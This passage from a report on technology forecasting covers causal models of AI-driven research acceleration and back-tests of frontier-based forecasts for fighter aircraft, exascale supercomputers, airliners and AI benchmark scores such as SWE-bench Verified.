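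The 9% estimate also leaves out AI's skill in choosing which experiments to run, often called research taste, though it counts AI's help in getting more research work from each unit of computing power. *TasteVal* (2026) compares this skill with that of human experts and adds it to the model as a second effect. The size of this effect depends on the share of experimental spending that AI systems direct, so it matters most in a fully automated laboratory.

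Two simulations suggest how much could depend on such effects:

- Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research.
- *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts ability on a scale that starts with an AI that can automate coding and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Research becomes ten times as fast along the way. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Someone who extended the pace of the first half would expect the end after 30 months instead of 18.

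Both results depend on assumed feedback strengths, so they illustrate what a constant rate could miss without showing that it will fail. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that AI will become central to AI development but predicts that friction will cancel much of the gain. It argues that as developers add more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is wasted or repeated, so progress stays closer to a straight line than an exponential.

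Sarma and colleagues object more generally that small changes in a causal model's uncertain parameters can move its forecast by decades. An influential 2020 model compared computing power with estimates of the computation the human brain performs and put the median arrival of human-level AI around 2050. Later analyses used much the same theory with newer trend data and gave dates around 2030. Causal models still rely on extrapolation, but they extrapolate spending, chip performance and research productivity instead of test scores. This helps only if those inputs are easier to predict or if there is a specific reason to expect one of them to change.

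The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far ahead the target is. For a target within a year or two, investments already under way largely determine the inputs, so extrapolation has fewer ways to go wrong. For a target beyond the late 2020s, the forecaster needs a view on whether spending can keep growing and how much research AI will do. Causal models can then supply the changes of rate that resampling can't. In the invented example, a forecaster might give the frontier a 50% chance of keeping its rate, a 30% chance of halving it after a year and a 20% chance of doubling it. The probability of reaching (12, 12) by year 4 would then be 70% with DEA and 20% with FDH.

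## Checking forecasts against what happened

An analyst can't check a forecast for year 4 until year 4, but can test the same method on past data, which is called a back-test. The analyst picks a cut-off date, forecasts later results using only the data from before it, and compares the forecasts with what happened.

### How to run a fair test

Suppose the cut-off for the five invented models is the end of year 1, and the target is 8-hour tasks at 6 standard tasks per dollar. Model E met that target in year 2, so the correct forecast is year 2.0.

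| Method | Expansion needed | Yearly rate | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.3 | 0.7 years too early |
| FDH | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.7 | 0.3 years too early |
| Trend in record task length | 1.33 | 1.00 | Never | – |

DEA does worse than FDH here because it starts from a blend of C and D with 5-hour tasks at 3.75 tasks per dollar. The record task length did not grow between year 0 and year 1, so a forecast that extends that trend never reaches 8 hours.

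A single forecast proves little, so the analyst moves the cut-off forward, recalculates everything and forecasts again. Forecasts from successive cut-offs use mostly the same data and often predict the same products, so ten cut-offs provide much less evidence than ten separate technologies would.

Information from the later period can leak into a forecast even when the analyst hides the later products. This happens when the analyst chooses the dimensions after seeing which ones mattered, uses scores revised after the cut-off, or uses a method that its developers adjusted until it fitted the known results.

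The test also needs a simple forecast for comparison, such as a trend on one dimension. A common way to express the result is

skill = 1 − (average error of the method / average error of the simple forecast)

A skill of 0 means the method was no better than the simple forecast, and a skill of 1 means it made no errors. The score depends heavily on which simple forecast the analyst chooses.

### Seven fighter aircraft

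The best-documented test of TFDEA compares it with Martino's regression. Inman and colleagues asked how well a defence analyst at the start of 1960 could predict when seven future US fighters would first fly, given their specifications. Both methods used Martino's four characteristics. TFDEA treated them as outputs and gave every aircraft the same input of 1.

| Aircraft | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Error (years) | Regression forecast | Error (years) |
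|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 | −3.0 | 1959.3 | −7.8 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 | +6.0 | 1962.6 | −8.4 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 | +7.0 | 1976.3 | +5.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 | +2.0 | 1967.6 | −4.4 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 | −2.2 | 1967.8 | −6.2 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 | −1.6 | 1971.8 | −6.3 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 | −4.2 | 1975.1 | −6.9 |

The average error, ignoring its direction, was 3.7 years for TFDEA and 6.5 years for the regression. TFDEA's skill relative to the regression was 42%.

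But a much simpler forecast does equally well. The imagined analyst knows that all seven aircraft will appear within the next 22 years. Guessing the midpoint, 1971, for each gives an average error of 3.7 years, so TFDEA has zero skill relative to that guess. TFDEA does give some information about the order in which the aircraft appear, which a single date for all of them cannot. Its forecasts have a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual dates, compared with about 0.7 for the regression's.

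The regression's main fault was that it forecast dates almost five years too early on average. If both methods were corrected for their average bias, the regression's average error would be 3.1 years and TFDEA's would be 3.8. Nobody could have made this correction in 1960, but it shows that TFDEA was more accurate because it better estimated the overall pace, not because it better predicted the differences in timing between aircraft.

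The regression was also a weak benchmark. Inman and colleagues describe 19 aircraft from before 1960, but the chart in an earlier version of the study shows only 12 from that period and seven later ones. The published fit statistics apparently cover all 19. They imply a standard deviation of 11.8 years for the first-flight dates, but the standard deviation of dates between 1944 and 1959 can't exceed 7.7 years. The forecasts must come from a different fit, because their squared errors add up to more than twice the published fit's total. If the forecasting fit used the 12 early aircraft, it estimated five coefficients from only 12 cases.

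*Improving Time to Market Forecasts* (Inman, Anderson and Harmon, 2005) reported the earlier version, which used the same seven aircraft but counted forward from 1959 in whole years instead of using effective dates. Its average error was 4.4 years, compared with 3.7 for the newer procedure. The forecast for the F-14 was 1968 in the earlier version and 1977 in the newer one, so details of the calculation can change a forecast by nine years. The lower average error is weak evidence for the newer procedure, because its developers already knew the seven dates.

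The two versions differ on statistical significance too. For the average error, the 2005 version gives a p-value of 7%. The 2006 version repeats this figure in its text, but its table gives 0.85%, which is the correct value for the new forecasts. This value still overstates the evidence, because the test treats the seven comparisons as independent even though every TFDEA forecast uses the same rate and every regression forecast uses the same equation.

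Both methods also used some later information, because Martino selected the four characteristics partly by a statistical search through data that included the later aircraft. An analyst in 1960 might have chosen others. The later information doesn't clearly favour either method, but it probably makes both look more accurate than they would have been at the time.

### Supercomputers and airliners

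The exascale forecast was a harder test because no exascale machine existed when Lim and colleagues published it in 2014, so they could not adjust the method to fit the answer. They predicted one would arrive between early 2021 and late 2022, while the official goal at the time was 2020.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in May 2022. The forecast was right about the date, which fell about six months from the middle of its range. It was also broadly right about the design. Lim and colleagues had compared three designs and expected either a hybrid system, which combines ordinary processors with accelerator chips, or a manycore system. TOP500 (2023) lists a small test version of Frontier with AMD processors and graphics chips, which makes it a hybrid.

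The forecast was less accurate about the supplier. The calculation had pointed to a Cray hybrid with Intel processors or an IBM Blue Gene machine. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, fits the first description, but it was not the first exascale machine.

Aurora also shows why a forecast should state every part of its target. TOP500 (2026) lists its speed as 1,012 petaflops, just over the exascale threshold, and its power consumption as 38.7 megawatts. The US goal was an exascale machine that used 20 megawatts, which requires 50 billion operations a second per watt. Aurora performs 26 billion, so it meets the speed target but not the energy target. The small test version of Frontier performs 63 billion, although a full-sized machine might not be as efficient.

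Forecasts based on speed alone were less accurate. In 2007 and 2008, forecasters who extended the trend in speed expected an exascale machine by 2018. *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* reports that the speed of the most powerful machines doubled every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years in the following decade. Extending the earlier pace therefore gave a date that was too early.

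A trend in energy efficiency alone would have given a more accurate forecast. Reaching the goal required a 23-fold improvement in efficiency, or about 4.5 doublings. According to the same analysis, efficiency doubled every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019. At that pace, the improvement would take 9.5 years, from 2013 to the middle of 2022. This calculation benefits from hindsight, since half of the decade came after the forecast. But it suggests that the forecast succeeded mainly because it included the dimension that was limiting designers. Combining several dimensions helps a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which one will be the limit.

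One successful forecast is limited evidence that the method works. Someone in 2014 who picked a two-year range at random between 2018 and 2026 would have been right a quarter of the time, so even a method that was certain to succeed would be only four times as likely to produce this result. The design prediction adds little evidence, because the forecast allowed two of the three candidates. Exascale machines also depend on government budgets, and a cut in funding could have made a technically sound forecast wrong.

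TFDEA was less accurate for airliners. Using data up to 2007 and a single average rate of improvement, it forecast that the Boeing 787-9 would enter service in 2022 or 2024, but the aircraft did so in 2014. The forecast used an average gain of 0.2% a year, and a rate of a little under 0.4% would have given the right date.

Long-range wide-body aircraft were improving faster than other airliners, and segment rates are meant for such cases. The arrival dates estimated with local rates for four newer airliner designs were consistent with what happened after 2007. Lim and Anderson's test on six earlier applications is broader evidence because it moved the cut-off date forward instead of relying on a single date.

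The comparison covered only two versions of TFDEA, so an improvement shows that segment rates are better than one average rate, but not that either is better than a simple trend. For the fighters, a method could have cut TFDEA's average error by a tenth and still been only slightly better than guessing 1971 every time. The six applications had also already been published, so the test used familiar data.

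### Forecasts of AI test scores

Pimpale and colleagues made a similar check on language models before publishing forecasts in February 2025. Their frontier has one measure of performance and one of time, and a model is on it if no earlier model scored higher. It does not include price or speed, so it is a list of record holders rather than a frontier in several dimensions of performance.

For the back-test, they took 38 models with Arena ratings and scores on six academic tests, and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then proceeded in three steps:

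1. Fit the equations to the first group and predict the second.
2. Fit them to the first two groups and predict the third.
3. Fit them to the first three groups and predict the fourth.

The paper counts errors only for models on the frontier. This matters because release date is a poor predictor of scores across all models, with a typical error of 14.6 points, the worst of the four predictors tested. Developers often release small, cheap models, and a new one may be much weaker than the previous year's best model.

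For frontier models, forecasting through Arena ratings had a typical error of 9.5 points and a skill of 24% against forecasting directly from release date. Forecasting through a common factor in the tests had a skill of 34%. Pimpale and colleagues still used Arena ratings for their real forecasts, because nearly all leading models had a rating and many lacked the test scores needed to calculate the common factor.

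Errors are likely to be larger in practice, for two reasons. Some of the test periods were only two months long, while the forecasts reached a year or more ahead. The back-test also used academic tests, while the forecasts concerned agents, which work through a task in many steps, as in the machine learning research engineering tasks of RE-Bench.

| Test and target | Harness | Score forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for the target | 95% interval |
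|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | Simple | 54% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 90% | Best public | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench, 90% | Simple | 55% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench, 90% | Best public | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench, score of 1 | METR's | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slightly slower than the forecast for the best harnesses. In Amin's collection of scores, the best result by March 2026 was 80.9%, at least six points below the 87% forecast for January. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April, so the forecast was about three months too early. The six-point error is smaller than the typical error in the back-test.

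The forecast date for 90% was also fairly accurate. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in July 2026, so models passed 90% at most four months after the central forecast and well within the interval. But the interval covers almost two years, and a single result inside it is only weak evidence that such intervals are the right width.

The SWE-bench forecast was too high, which is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They had fitted them almost entirely to models from before the rise of reasoning models, and progress on general capability did speed up afterwards. One possible reason for the error is that the data for the best harnesses mixed very different systems. Some of the apparent trend may have come from people improving the harnesses, which can't continue at the same pace forever.

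The separate forecast of 54% for the simple harness can't be checked against developers' published scores. A fair check requires running new models with the same three tools and the same limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

Cybench results need the same care, because a score from many attempts per task would measure something different from what was forecast. On RE-Bench, the interval covers almost eight years, so hardly any plausible outcome could contradict it. The interval is appropriately wide, given that Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models on that test.

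Possible errors in SWE-bench Verified also limit what the result shows. Ho and colleagues warn that some benchmarks have high error rates, citing a 2025 review of the test by Brand and Denain. If more than 3% of the tasks reject correct repairs, skill at repairing software can't alone produce a score of 97%, and the model may have learned some of the expected answers in training. The forecast would then be roughly right about the score but not about the ability it was meant to measure.

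### The arrival of reasoning models

A capability index avoids some of these problems because no single test or harness dominates it. Ho and colleagues checked theirs by taking the trend among record holders as of the start of September 2024 and extending it in a straight line. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year.

They chose this cut-off as the hardest case because every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. Coming close even at a turning point is some evidence for the method. But one cut-off doesn't give an average error, and tests at dates without such a shift would show how well the method usually works.

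Whether "slightly" is the right word depends on the scale. In a separate analysis of the trend, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 after it. Someone who extended the slower trend from April 2024 would have been about 0.45 units too low by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. That gap equals about eight months of progress at the faster rate or, by their equation for time horizons, the difference between a model that handles one-hour tasks and one that handles five-hour tasks. The forecaster of September 2024 had a few more months of data and would probably have done somewhat better.

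A strict version of this test would also recalculate the index using only the benchmark scores available in September 2024, because later results can change the estimated capability of older models.

Ho and colleagues studied whether a forecaster could have noticed the change of pace in time to correct the forecast, using simulated data in which they had set the change themselves. When the speed of progress doubled for all models, their procedure usually detected it within two to three months, provided the scores were only moderately noisy.

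But the procedure also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none, and in 54% under the worst conditions. Suppose that progress accelerates in one out of five periods and that the procedure always detects it. With a false alarm rate of 38%, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look more closely. A forecaster who doubled the rate after every alarm would often make the forecast worse.

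### Errors in the rate and errors in the measure

In these cases, the time between the forecast and the event ranges from 11 months to 22 years, so it helps to compare each error with that interval.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Dimensions of performance | Result | Error as a share of time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters, TFDEA | 14 years on average | 4 | 3.7 years off on average | 27% |
| Fighters, regression | 14 years on average | 4 | 6.5 years off on average, mostly too early | 47% |
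| Boeing 787-9, single rate | 7 years | Several | 8 to 10 years too late | Over 100% |
| Exascale computer | 8 years | 3 | Within the range, 6 months after its middle | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 87% | 11 months | 1 | About 3 months too early | 27% |
| Capability index | 1 year | 1, combining 38 tests | Slightly too low | – |

The SWE-bench forecast was off by three months and the fighter forecasts by almost four years, but these errors were equally large relative to how far ahead each forecast was made. There are too few cases, and the technologies differ in too many other ways, to tell whether using more dimensions makes forecasts better or worse.

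A forecast can fail because the frontier moved faster or slower than expected, or because the chosen dimensions did not capture what designers were improving. When a method has forecast several products, one can distinguish these causes by calculating the yearly rate that would have given the right date for each product. If these rates are similar to each other but differ from the one used, the rate was wrong, whereas if they are scattered around the one used, the problem is the choice of dimensions.

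For TFDEA's seven fighters, the required gains were:

| F-4E | F-20 | F-16 | F-18 | F-15 | F-14 | F-5E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

Their average is about 7.2% a year, and TFDEA used 6.9%, so the rate was almost right and most of the error came from the measure. A better estimate of the rate would not have helped with the F-5E or the F-14. The F-5E stands out because the four characteristics leave out its short range. For the F-14, part of the problem is the tie between its possible comparison points.

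The regression had the opposite problem. Six of its seven errors, again all except the F-5E's, had the same sign and were between four and nine years, which points to a wrong rate of improvement. The 787-9 forecast also failed mainly because of its rate, which was an average that included parts of the market that had almost stopped improving. The extension of the index from September 2024 failed mainly for the same reason, because a new kind of training changed the rate of progress.

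On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of measure mattered more than any error in the rate. The forecast for the best harnesses was wrong by three or four months. The forecast dates for the simple harness and the best ones were 22 months apart, although both forecasts used the same trend in Arena ratings.
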